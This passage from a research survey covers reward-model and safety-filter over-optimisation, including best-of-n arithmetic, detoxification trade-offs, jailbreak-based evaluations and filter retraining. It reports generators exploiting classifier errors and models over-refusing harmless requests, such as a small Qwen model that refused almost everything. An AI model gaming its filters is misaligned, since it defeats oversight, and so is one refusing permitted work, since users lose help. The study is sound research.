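More training data also raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data did not help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 gave a substantially higher score.

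The size of the generator mattered much less. A generator with 6 billion parameters started from better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

A KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the score during reinforcement learning, did not help either. The gold score depended only on how far the generator had moved, so the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping early. For a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

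KL distance is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gain, and it began to over-optimise at a correspondingly larger KL. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

They also calculated, without testing it, what would happen if developers collected fresh labels and retrained the proxy along the way. Suppose that the total distance d consists of k equal stages, each with a new proxy. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final score under reinforcement learning is

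k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. It delays the fall but does not reduce the noise that separates the proxy from the gold score at the start. The formula must fail for large k, since it would otherwise imply unlimited gains from ever shorter stages.

### Later tests

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same curve in methods that have no separate reward model. These methods train the generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the best known is Direct Preference Optimization. They tested three such methods on a summarising task, using generators of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven limits on how far each could move from its starting point. The gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the generator's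 summary to the one in the dataset.

All three methods produced a hump-shaped curve. With the loosest limits, the generators did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest generator began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the methods. Under these methods a single network acts as both the generator and an implicit reward model, so a larger generator is also a larger proxy. This may explain why generator size had only a weak effect in the 2022 experiments but a stronger one here.

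The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data support a rise followed by a fall, but are not enough to determine which formula describes it.

The most direct recent test is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, who take up the irregular effect of training data. They ask how much gold score a proxy trained on M comparisons can deliver at best. In their model, gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt. They prove that no method of selection can gain more than

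σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence. The two terms are two separate limits. Moving a distance K from the original generator can gain at most σ√(2K), which matches the early, straight part of the 2022 curves when plotted against d. And M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so selection can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those, and the expected maximum of m normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log m). They also construct cases that reach the bound to within a constant factor.

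To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to compare answers from a 4-billion-parameter generator. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold gain at any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

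The evidence is therefore strong for some kind of logarithm but weaker for its square root. A line in log M explained 99.0% for the same proxy, and a statistical test could not distinguish the two fits. For the larger proxies, the square root fitted significantly better when labels were noise-free. The paper's headline range of 97% to 99% also applies only to noise-free labels. When the experimenters added realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels, the fit dropped to around 95% or 96%, and for the smallest proxy log M fitted slightly better than its square root.

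The design also increases the number of labels and the number of prompts together. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a better peak comes from more labels or from more varied prompts.

In either case, returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted KL should grow with log M. Since the KL of best-of-n grows with log n, ten times as much data would justify at most about ten times as many samples. However, their formula levels off and never falls, so it predicts how high the peak can be but not how bad the results get beyond it.

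The 2022 and 2026 experiments both calculate the KL of best-of-n with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound. If a generator has two equally likely outputs, the true KL never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that n samples are unlikely to contain a repeat. Long free-form answers usually meet that condition, but short outputs may not.

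### A filter's curve in miniature

The same design works for a content filter if the filter's score is the proxy. Suppose that a generator's output consists of

- 1% harmful text, which the filter scores 0.9
- 0.01% harmless oddities, which it scores 0.99
- 98.99% ordinary harmless text, which it scores 0.1.

The filter flags anything that scores at least 0.5. A program draws n texts and keeps the one with the highest score.

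The kept text is harmful if the n draws include at least one harmful text and no oddity. The chance of drawing no oddity is 0.9999ⁿ. The chance of drawing neither an oddity nor a harmful text is 0.9899ⁿ. So

share of kept texts that are harmful = 0.9999ⁿ − 0.9899ⁿ

share of kept texts that the filter flags = 1 − 0.9899ⁿ

and precision is the first divided by the second.

| n | Average filter score of kept text | Kept text is harmful | Kept text is an oddity | Precision |
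|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 1% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.61 | 63% | 1% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 37% | 63% | 37% |

The filter and its cutoff are the same in every row. The average score rises throughout, so it doesn't show when the search for harmful texts starts to fail. The share of harmful texts peaks at about 95% near n = 460 and then falls, because large samples nearly always contain an oddity that gets the highest score. By n = 46,000, the kept text is harmful only 1% of the time, the same as with no selection.

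Precision, by contrast, starts at 99% and declines from the first extra sample, although the decline is hardly visible until n reaches the hundreds. The point where over-optimisation appears to begin therefore depends on the gold measure. Someone collecting examples of harmful text would care about the share of kept texts that are harmful, and could reasonably go to n = 460. For someone judging how far to trust a flag, every increase in n makes the flag slightly less reliable.

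The damage comes from the order of the scores. If the filter gave the oddities 0.85 instead of 0.99, it would flag the same texts and get the same result on an ordinary test at a fixed cutoff. Its precision at n = 1 would still be 99%. But harmful texts would now rank above the oddities, so precision would rise to 99.4% at n = 100 and almost 100% at n = 1,000.

In this example, an oddity that makes up one text in 10,000 has little effect until n is a substantial fraction of 10,000, so an experiment that stopped at n = 100 would show a precision of 98% and not reveal the problem. The decline also need not follow the 2022 formula. Under that formula, the gain falls to zero at twice the distance of the peak, but here it does so at about 1.4 times that distance.

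Tied scores make the usual formula overstate the KL on the horizontal axis. With ties broken at random, the true KL at n = 10,000 is 6.9, while the formula gives 8.2. The true KL can never exceed 9.2, the value it would have if every kept text were an oddity. Real filters that round their scores, or give many texts the maximum score, would produce similar ties. Plotting against n on a logarithmic scale avoids this problem.

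### Measuring a real filter

To measure this curve for a real filter, an experimenter should fix the filter, cutoff, generator and set of prompts before starting. If the prompts changed along with n, the experimenter couldn't separate the effect of optimisation from the effect of a change in topic.

The next step is to draw a large pool of texts for each prompt and score them all once. There is no need to draw new samples for each n. If the pool contains N texts in order of score, from lowest to highest, then the text in position i is the best of a random group of n with probability

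C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging over the pool with these weights gives the result for any n up to N, with much less random variation than a single draw. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both use an estimator of this kind.

People, or a separate model that had no part in training the filter, then label the texts that win at some value of n. The labellers should not have access to a text's score or the n at which it won. For large n, most of the weight falls on a few top-scoring texts per prompt, which limits the number of texts that need labels. For each n, the experimenter plots the average filter score, the share of kept texts that the filter flags, the share that are harmful, and precision, all using the same weights.

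The number of prompts limits the accuracy at the far end of the curve. When n equals the size of the pool, each prompt contributes only its highest-scoring text. With 128 prompts, as in the 2026 experiment, a measured precision of 90% would be uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way. A sample of this size is large enough to detect the fall to 37% in the example but not the fall from 99% to 98%.

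To test for false alarms, the experimenter keeps the texts that the filter scores highest. To test for misses, the experimenter keeps the lowest-scoring texts, which pass the filter, and measures how many are harmful. The two curves can differ considerably because the harmless texts that a filter overrates may have nothing in common with the harmful ones it underrates.

### Published results that come close

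No published study appears to plot a safety filter's precision against n. The closest evidence comes from code and mathematics checkers, which also accept or reject each text, and from one audit of models that judge harmfulness.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. More attempts do not make a passing program less likely to be wrong, so false passes limit accuracy however much computing power the developer uses. When wrong programs were also penalised, the best number of attempts was often below 10. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that the gap between automatic and manual marking persisted at different values of n.

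*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that answers which pass a checker only after many attempts are more often wrong. Correct answers to hard problems are rare, so the same base-rate arithmetic applies as for rare harm. If a share ρ of the answers to a problem pass, a share α are correct, and a wrong answer passes with probability ε, then a passing answer is wrong with probability (1 − α)ε/ρ. With ε = 0.1%, about 1% of passing answers are wrong on a problem where one answer in ten passes, rising to about half where one in 500 passes.

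These findings are compatible. In the filter example, a program that kept the first text to score above 0.5 would have 99% precision however many attempts it took, because every flagged text would have the same chance of being an oddity. Precision falls with n when the program keeps sampling and picks the highest-scoring text, or when the late successes come from prompts that rarely produce a true success. An operator who only needs a text above the cutoff should therefore stop at the first one.

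*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) comes closest to testing a filter. It examines "judges", models that rate whether an answer is harmful, in experiments where researchers try to get language models to comply with harmful requests. One judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 and flagged those above 0.5, and people labelled 6,642 of the flagged answers. To correct for false alarms, the study multiplied each method's reported success rate by the judge's precision on that method's output. On one small model, best-of-n, with up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest reported success rate of the methods compared and the lowest corrected rate. Much of its apparent success came from false alarms, which were bound to occur in such a large sample.

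That result is in the direction the filter example predicts, but it compares methods rather than values of n. The same study also tracked several methods during optimisation, and both the human ratings of harm and the judges' accuracy stayed largely flat. Since people had labelled only flagged answers, a flat human rating suggests that precision was not falling. This is weak evidence against the predicted decline, because several of the methods do not use a judge's score while they optimise and so put no optimisation pressure on it.

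Two studies trained generators against a toxicity classifier and compared its scores with those of other classifiers, with different results. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) found that some methods exploited the classifier's errors, while *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) found that its scores still correlated strongly with those of other classifiers. Agreement among classifiers is limited evidence that they are right, since they may share the same mistakes. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were sometimes almost unanimous about a type of request and still disagreed with the human labels.

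### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model is itself a proxy. In the riddle example, the best of 30,000 answers said that a pothole holds water, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave "A sponge". Every point on the gold curve contains errors like this. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not capture the difference between the labels and what people want, and that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to carry over to human judgement.

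Errors shared by the proxy and gold models make the proxy look safer than it is. If the gold model in the filter example mistook half of the oddities for harmful texts, the measured precision at n = 10,000 would be 68%, when the true figure is 37%. If it mistook all of them, the curve would show no over-optimisation. Human labels remove the errors that come from similar training, but the same alarming words can mislead people too.

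Reward models also differ from filters, so the values of α and β fitted for a reward model can't be used to predict how many samples a given filter can withstand. A reward model learns from comparisons, and its score means something only relative to other answers, which is why Gao and colleagues could shift every average to zero without losing anything. A filter's operator instead compares each score with a fixed cutoff. The gold curve in the reward model experiments also shows an average score rather than precision, and an average can hold steady while precision falls if the harmful texts that remain are more severe.

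The generators in 2022 were also too weak to work out how the proxy behaved and manipulate it deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for generators that can do this. Best-of-n only selects among texts that the generator would have written anyway, so a filter that does well on this curve could still fail against a writer who studies its decisions.

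## Experiments that optimise text against a filter

Changing a generator to raise or lower the scores a filter gives its texts can reduce the filter's precision. Lowering the scores can remove harmful texts from the flagged set faster than false alarms, while raising them can add false alarms. A generator that only learns to score below the cutoff may write many texts close to it, where the filter is least certain.

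### Pushing toxicity scores down

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tried to make a language model with 1.4 billion parameters less toxic. They intervened at three points:

- Training data: they scored the documents in the model's training set, a large web collection called C4, with Perspective API and trained new models without the documents that scored above a cutoff. Cutoffs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.
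- Decoding: the model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt and stopped at the first one that a toxicity classifier scored below 0.01. If none did, it returned the one with the lowest score. This classifier was a separate model trained on CivilComments, so the score used for selection was not the one used for evaluation.
- Steering: as the model wrote, a small classifier attached to its internal representations pushed them towards text that it predicted to be non-toxic, while a KL term kept the model close to its original predictions. This method has the name Plug and Play Language Models, or PPLM.

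The evaluation used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 openings of English web text. The model wrote 25 continuations of each opening, and the measure was the share of openings with at least one continuation that Perspective scored above 0.5.

| Intervention | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Training data, cutoff 0.05 | 41% | 17% |
| Decoding | 31% | 5% |
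| Steering | 76% | 25% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

With scores this low, Welbl and colleagues doubted that further reductions would mean anything, so they turned to human raters. They prepared 300 continuations for each setting. Because high scores had become rare, they included more high-scoring texts and weighted the ratings to compensate. At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each continuation, using a slightly adapted version of Perspective's labelling instructions to judge whether it added to the toxicity of the prompt. The experimenters discarded "not sure" ratings, counted "not toxic" as 0 and both "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1, and averaged the results.

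Average human-rated toxicity also fell, largely in line with the average Perspective score. But among continuations that scored above 0.75, people rated far fewer as toxic than would be expected from the scores, and the gap grew as the interventions became stronger or were combined. After strong interventions, most continuations in this range were false positives. They included tasting notes for a Belgian-style ale, which scored 0.90, and an advertisement for a music program called "Idiot B+", which scored 0.81.

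The direction of this effect is better established than its size. The sampling plan took only 45 texts per setting (15%) from the top quarter of the scale, and only three such texts were available with all three interventions combined. Raters also agreed only moderately. Some did not know whether a neutral report about war or a quotation of someone else's insult should count as toxic, and a different answer would change the number of false positives. Across the whole scale, the rank correlation between scores and ratings fell from 0.49 to 0.30 with the strictest training filter, but it was 0.49 again with all three interventions.

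### How precision can fall while the text improves

Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of a generator's texts, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly. The developer then trains the generator to lower the filter's scores, which removes 95% of the correct flags and 30% of the wrong ones. That leaves 45 correct flags and 70 wrong ones, so precision falls from 90% to 39%, although the generator now writes fewer flagged texts of both kinds.

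Training multiplies the ratio of true to false flags by the share of true flags that survive, divided by the share of false flags that survive. Here the ratio falls from 9 to 9 × 0.05/0.70, or about 0.64. Precision falls whenever training removes a larger share of true flags than of false ones, which is what the developer wants. A perfect intervention would remove every harmful text and leave every harmless one alone, reducing precision to zero.

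The fall in precision does not show over-optimisation, because average human-rated toxicity, the gold measure, was still improving. Precision fell because the base rate of harmful text fell, which is also why precision is low in traffic where harm is rare. Low precision after training means the remaining flags need checking, but it does not show that the training went wrong.

A given score also implies a lower chance of toxicity when toxic texts are rarer. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a dataset that was half toxic. If a score of 0.75 was accurate on that dataset, the earlier correction for prevalence gives a text with that score a 25% chance of being toxic when 10% of a generator's output is toxic, and a 3% chance when 1% is. Welbl and colleagues describe the scores as calibrated probabilities, while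 Hartmann and colleagues say that they correspond to no real-world quantity. Both descriptions could be partly right if the scores are calibrated only for that balanced mixture.

The kind of text that the filter flagged also changed. Among the original model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 4.1% contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all its continuations. With the strictest training filter, the share among high-scoring texts rose to 30.2%. For "muslim" it rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 continuations as a rough check and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. The share for "gay" could have risen this much without the new model mentioning gay people more often, if the number of high-scoring texts containing the word stayed the same while the total fell to about a seventh. The training filter may have removed ordinary insults and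 left texts that Perspective overrates because of a single word.

Precision also doesn't count harmful texts that the filter misses. If the filter in the example had missed 100 harmful texts and training left all of them in place, recall would have fallen from 90% to 31%, because the filter would catch only 45 of the remaining 145. The people in the experiment also rated low-scoring texts, and average toxicity still fell, so the interventions did not just move toxicity to where Perspective couldn't detect it. But some of the optimisation was mild. Choosing the best of four continuations, for instance, gives a KL divergence of at most 0.64. A generator that learned from Perspective's score over thousands of attempts might behave differently.

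Welbl and colleagues could not tell whether lowering the scores further would reduce toxicity or only worsen the side effects. In the example, eliminating the last 115 flags would remove 45 harmful texts and 70 harmless ones.

### What the generators stopped writing

One side effect was a general loss of quality. The model with the strictest training filter predicted ordinary web text about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third of its parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of how well a model uses earlier parts of a passage, its accuracy was 34.9%, down from 50.1%. Human raters noticed little of this in short continuations, and their ratings for grammar, clarity and consistency all stayed within four percentage points of the original's.

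The loss was larger for text by and about minorities. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but afterwards it did worse on those about women. Among the four ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. Predictions also worsened more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in what the study calls White-aligned English. Perspective scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned ones, so filtering on its scores would probably remove more text in African-American English.

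Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2, an earlier language model. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The steering method PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned a minority identity. They also tested another steering method, GeDi, at different strengths. Perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English in the original model, and almost 400 times as high at GeDi's highest strength. Each tweet in one dialect had an equivalent in the other, so a difference in topic cannot easily explain the gap.

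They also gave the models 50 prompts in each dialect and asked people to compare the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. All the methods reduced toxicity, but quality was consistently lower for prompts in African-American English. When asked which continuation stayed on topic better, raters chose GeDi's half as often for those prompts as for prompts in White-aligned English. Comparing continuations directly with the original model's may detect small losses that the separate ratings in the DeepMind study did not.

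Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments used to train the toxicity classifiers. Labellers unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and a lot of real abuse is directed at minorities, so the classifiers associate both the dialect and the names of minority groups with toxicity. A generator optimised against such a classifier learns to avoid both.

The drop in false alarms during training is therefore not entirely a benefit. Some of the 30 that disappeared in the example may have gone because the generator stopped writing harmless texts about a minority. Texts that are never written produce no flags or appeals, so an operator's records would show this loss as an improvement in the false-positive rate.

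Average prediction error can also fail to reveal such a loss. Welbl and colleagues consider a filter that rejects a generator's unwanted texts but lets each one through with a small probability ε. They prove that this filter can't raise the average error per token by more than −(ln ε)/n on a text of n tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes). With ε at one in 100 million and n = 100, the limit is 0.18. A filter that rejected every text mentioning a female actor could remove almost all such texts from a generator's output and still stay within that limit.

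Automatic scores can also show a difference where human raters find none. When the training data was filtered most strictly, 22% of prompts in African-American English had at least one continuation that Perspective scored above 0.5, compared with 14% of prompts in White-aligned English. When people rated 100 continuations for each dialect, average toxicity was 0.02 for African-American English and 0.04 for White-aligned English, a difference well within the margin of error.

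### The closure of Perspective API

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective API will close after 31 December 2026. Researchers will then be unable to repeat the 2021 experiment with the same filter. Jigsaw had already changed the filter by retraining it, without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test that rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. A developer who used the later version could have reported a large improvement without changing the generator.

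Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Using it for both purposes hides its mistakes. If Perspective wrongly rates a harmless topic as toxic, a model that can no longer discuss the topic scores better. To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. These scores will help researchers study Perspective's errors on existing texts, but not on a new generator's output.

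### Stopping at the cutoff

Pushing scores up can produce false positives directly, as with the generators described earlier that exploited a toxicity classifier's errors.

A generator rewarded only for passing a filter gets no extra reward for scoring far below the cutoff. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that training a generator to avoid being blocked often pushes its texts towards the cutoff, where the filter blocks more safe texts and passes more harmful ones. They propose rewarding the generator for keeping its texts far from the cutoff, on either side, because clearly safe texts pass and clearly harmful ones are easy to block.

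Their argument rests on a short theorem. Let t be a text's score and τ the cutoff. U₀(t) is the expected value of passing a text with that score, and U₁(t) is the expected value of blocking it. The theorem assumes that

- U₀ never rises as the score rises
- U₁ never falls as the score rises
- the cutoff is optimal, so that U₀(τ) = U₁(τ).

When the score t is below the cutoff τ, the system passes the text and gets utility U₀(t), which is at least U₀(τ). When t is above τ, the system blocks the text and gets U₁(t), which is at least U₁(τ). Since U₀(τ) = U₁(τ), the system's utility is lowest at the cutoff and never falls as the score moves away in either direction.

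The earlier rule for weighing misses against false alarms gives the same result. If a miss has a loss of 50 and a false alarm a loss of 1, expected loss is highest, at 0.98, for a text exactly at the cutoff of 1/51. It is 0.5 both for a text with a 1% chance of harm, which passes, and for one with a 50% chance, which is blocked. At 0% or 100%, it is zero.

Ball and Haupt give three conditions that together guarantee the assumption about U₁. The chance of harm must never fall as the score rises. Blocking a harmful text must be at least as good as blocking a harmless one. Among harmful texts, and separately among harmless ones, blocking must not become worse as the score rises. Similar conditions cover U₀. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that there is no reason to expect a benefit if the filter is confidently wrong about some kinds of harm.

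Training can create that problem. The theorem applies to a fixed generator, but training changes which texts receive each score, and so can change U₀ and U₁. Distance from the cutoff is also a proxy score that a generator can over-optimise. In the earlier example of a filter that scored harmless oddities at 0.99, a generator rewarded for extreme scores could learn to write more oddities.

The theorem also does not show that distance is a fair way to compare texts on opposite sides of the cutoff. Ball and Haupt set the cutoff at 0.5 and use the reward

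R = u + |t − 0.5|,

where u is a separate model's rating of the answer's quality. With the costs above and a calibrated score, a text scoring 0.2 would pass at an expected cost of 10, while one scoring 0.55 would be blocked at a cost of only 0.45. Yet the distance part of the reward gives the first text 0.3 and the second 0.05. A developer who considers misses much worse than false alarms would therefore need to change the cutoff in the reward as well as in the filter.

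### What happened in training

Ball and Haupt trained four generators with reinforcement learning on 7,880 prompts. About half were jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and the rest were ordinary instructions and openly harmful questions. The filter was Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 rated the combined output of the generator and filter for helpfulness from 1 to 4 and for harmfulness from 0 to 3. A blocked answer automatically received the lowest score on both scales. In a second version of the experiment, Ball and Haupt left out u and rewarded only distance from the cutoff.

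| Generator and parameters | Measure | Before training | Quality and distance | Distance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Helpfulness | 2.13 | 2.26 | 1.40 |
| | Harmfulness | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Helpfulness | 2.72 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| | Harmfulness | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | Helpfulness | 2.63 | 2.66 | 2.67 |
| | Harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
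| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Helpfulness | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.80 |
| | Harmfulness | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

With the full reward, harmfulness fell for every generator. The gains in helpfulness were statistically significant for the smallest Qwen model and for Gemma but not for the 7-billion-parameter model. The largest model became slightly less helpful, but the loss was not significant even at the 10% level. When distance was the only reward, the smallest model refused almost everything. A refusal is clearly safe, so it gets nearly the full reward, and this model was apparently too weak to find a better way to get it.

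The averages combine different results for different types of prompt. On openly harmful questions, the largest model's helpfulness fell significantly, from 2.89 to 2.56, but on ordinary instructions it barely changed. The drop on harmful questions may be partly desirable, because the judge rated helpfulness without regard to safety. A developer whose users send a different mix of prompts would get a different average.

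Much of the improvement may come from the quality reward, u. Ball and Haupt also trained each generator on u alone. Compared with those generators, adding the distance reward made Gemma significantly less harmful, but it made the smallest and largest Qwen models significantly less helpful without making either significantly less harmful. Training on distance alone worked about as well as training on u alone for the three larger generators, and it made Gemma less harmful than u alone did.

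The experiment does not directly test the claim that motivated it. No generator was trained only to avoid being blocked, so the results do not show that such training makes texts gather at the cutoff. Few texts were near the cutoff even before training. On jailbreak prompts, 80% to 93% of the untrained generators' answers scored below 0.1 or above 0.9, and training raised this to 97% to 100%. The study also reports no precision or recall for the filter, so any reduction in false alarms has to be inferred from the ratings.

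Those ratings came from language models, without human labels to check them. Gemini 2.5 Flash also rated all four generators trained on distance alone as less harmful after training. But it rated three of them as less helpful, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Gemma, which GPT-4.1 had rated slightly more helpful. Only the largest model improved on both measures according to both judges. Each result also comes from a single training run. When Ball and Haupt repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, they found no significant change in either measure.

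The results also depended on the filter. With ShieldGemma, a 2-billion-parameter filter, the 7-billion-parameter model's harmfulness fell from 0.46 to 0.11, but its helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10. With a 125-million-parameter filter, helpfulness fell less, from 3.02 to 2.71. Ball and Haupt suggest that the method needs a sufficiently capable filter, though these two results show that filter size alone does not determine how much helpfulness is lost.

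Another variant shows the danger of relying on a filter to catch harmful text that training has encouraged. Ball and Haupt rewarded the generator for more clearly harmful answers to prompts that a classifier rated unsafe, expecting the filter to block them more easily. The number of blocked answers from the largest model rose from 33 to 305, but its average harmfulness after filtering nearly doubled, from 0.14 to 0.27. Helpfulness also fell, because more answers were blocked. Higher recall would not have made the system safer if the number of harmful drafts grew faster than the share that got through shrank.

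### Training a generator to refuse too much

The smallest Qwen model's collapse is an extreme case of over-refusal, in which a generator refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The generator is in effect filtering requests itself, and each refusal of a harmless request is a false positive.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a milder form of this at Anthropic. Early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated answers to every remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The paper attributes this to "over-optimizing" for harmlessness while doing too little to improve helpfulness.

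They compared the assistant's scores during training with the scores of the answers used to train the reward model. On ordinary requests, the assistant's helpfulness scores were within the usual range. On prompts meant to provoke harm, its harmlessness scores reached the top end of the range, where the reward model had seen few examples. The assistant could reach these scores easily by refusing, since a reply such as "I can't answer that" requires only recognising that a request might be harmful.

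The way Bai and colleagues collected their data made this worse. People who tried to provoke harmful replies saw two answers at a time and picked the more harmful one. These comparisons trained the reward model to penalise harmful answers but gave it little information about what a good answer to a harmful request would look like, such as one that explained the problem and tried to change the user's mind. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests. They also proposed asking people to choose the best answer instead of the worst.

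This use of "over-optimisation" is broader than the strict sense. As the harmlessness score rose, the answers became less helpful, which the score did not measure, but Bai and colleagues did not show that they became more harmful. They came closer to the strict sense in a separate experiment, where they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised the assistant against one of the models. The two models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores. This shows that the assistant was exploiting quirks of that model, but not that its answers were getting worse.

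In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) tried to reduce over-refusal without giving up safety. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers. They argue that such models often refuse as soon as one interpretation of a request looks harmful, without considering others. On harmful prompts, they used OpenAI's moderation score to reward both harmful content in the model's reasoning, up to a score of 0.3, and a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpfulness.

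The first attempt added the two safety rewards and applied the sum to the whole text. The final answers quickly became safe, and nearly all further gains in reward then came from making the reasoning more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. Giving the reasoning and the answer separate rewards prevented this.

Kim and Kumar measured safety as the share of attacks the model withstood, and compliance as the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts it did not refuse. They combined the two as a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of their squares. The new model scored 0.930, while the same model trained only on the safety of its final answers to harmful prompts scored 0.892. The combined measure slightly favours uneven results. For example, a model with 100% safety and 80% compliance scores 0.906, while one with 90%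 on both scores 0.900. For each method, Kim and Kumar averaged the weights of four training runs into one model, so the comparison does not show how much the results vary between runs.

They then replaced the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text from another model. On one set of harmful prompts, the final answers had an average safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the model trained only on the final answer. But that score came from the same moderation service that had supplied the reward, so the higher score could mean that the answers were safer or that the model had learned to suit the classifier.

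## Experiments that train or tune the filter to catch more

A developer can try to make a filter miss less by retraining it, having it reason before it decides, or adjusting its instructions and cutoff. Some of these changes improve the precision–recall curve, and others only move the filter along it.

### Adding attacks to the training data

Semalith is a small safety classifier for prompt injection, general harm and topics covered by financial regulation. In *Semalith v1.4*, its developer, Addagada (2026), describes two large additions to the training data. Version 1.3 added 13,827 rows of attacks and other harmful text to the original 43,259 because the filter was missing well-disguised injections. Version 1.4 added another 19,118 rows, mostly about financial services but including some attacks.

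| Measure | Version 1 | Version 1.3 | Version 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on Mosscap, levels 6 to 8 | 0.47–0.58 | 0.79–0.91 | 0.80–0.89 |
| Recall on WildJailbreak | 0.840 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| False-positive rate on BeaverTails | 0.350 | 0.474 | 0.446 |
| F1 on ToxicChat | not given | 0.624 | 0.538 |

Mosscap contains attempts to extract secrets from a defended language model, and WildJailbreak contains jailbreaks. BeaverTails is a set of questions and answers with safety labels, and ToxicChat is a set of real messages to a chatbot.

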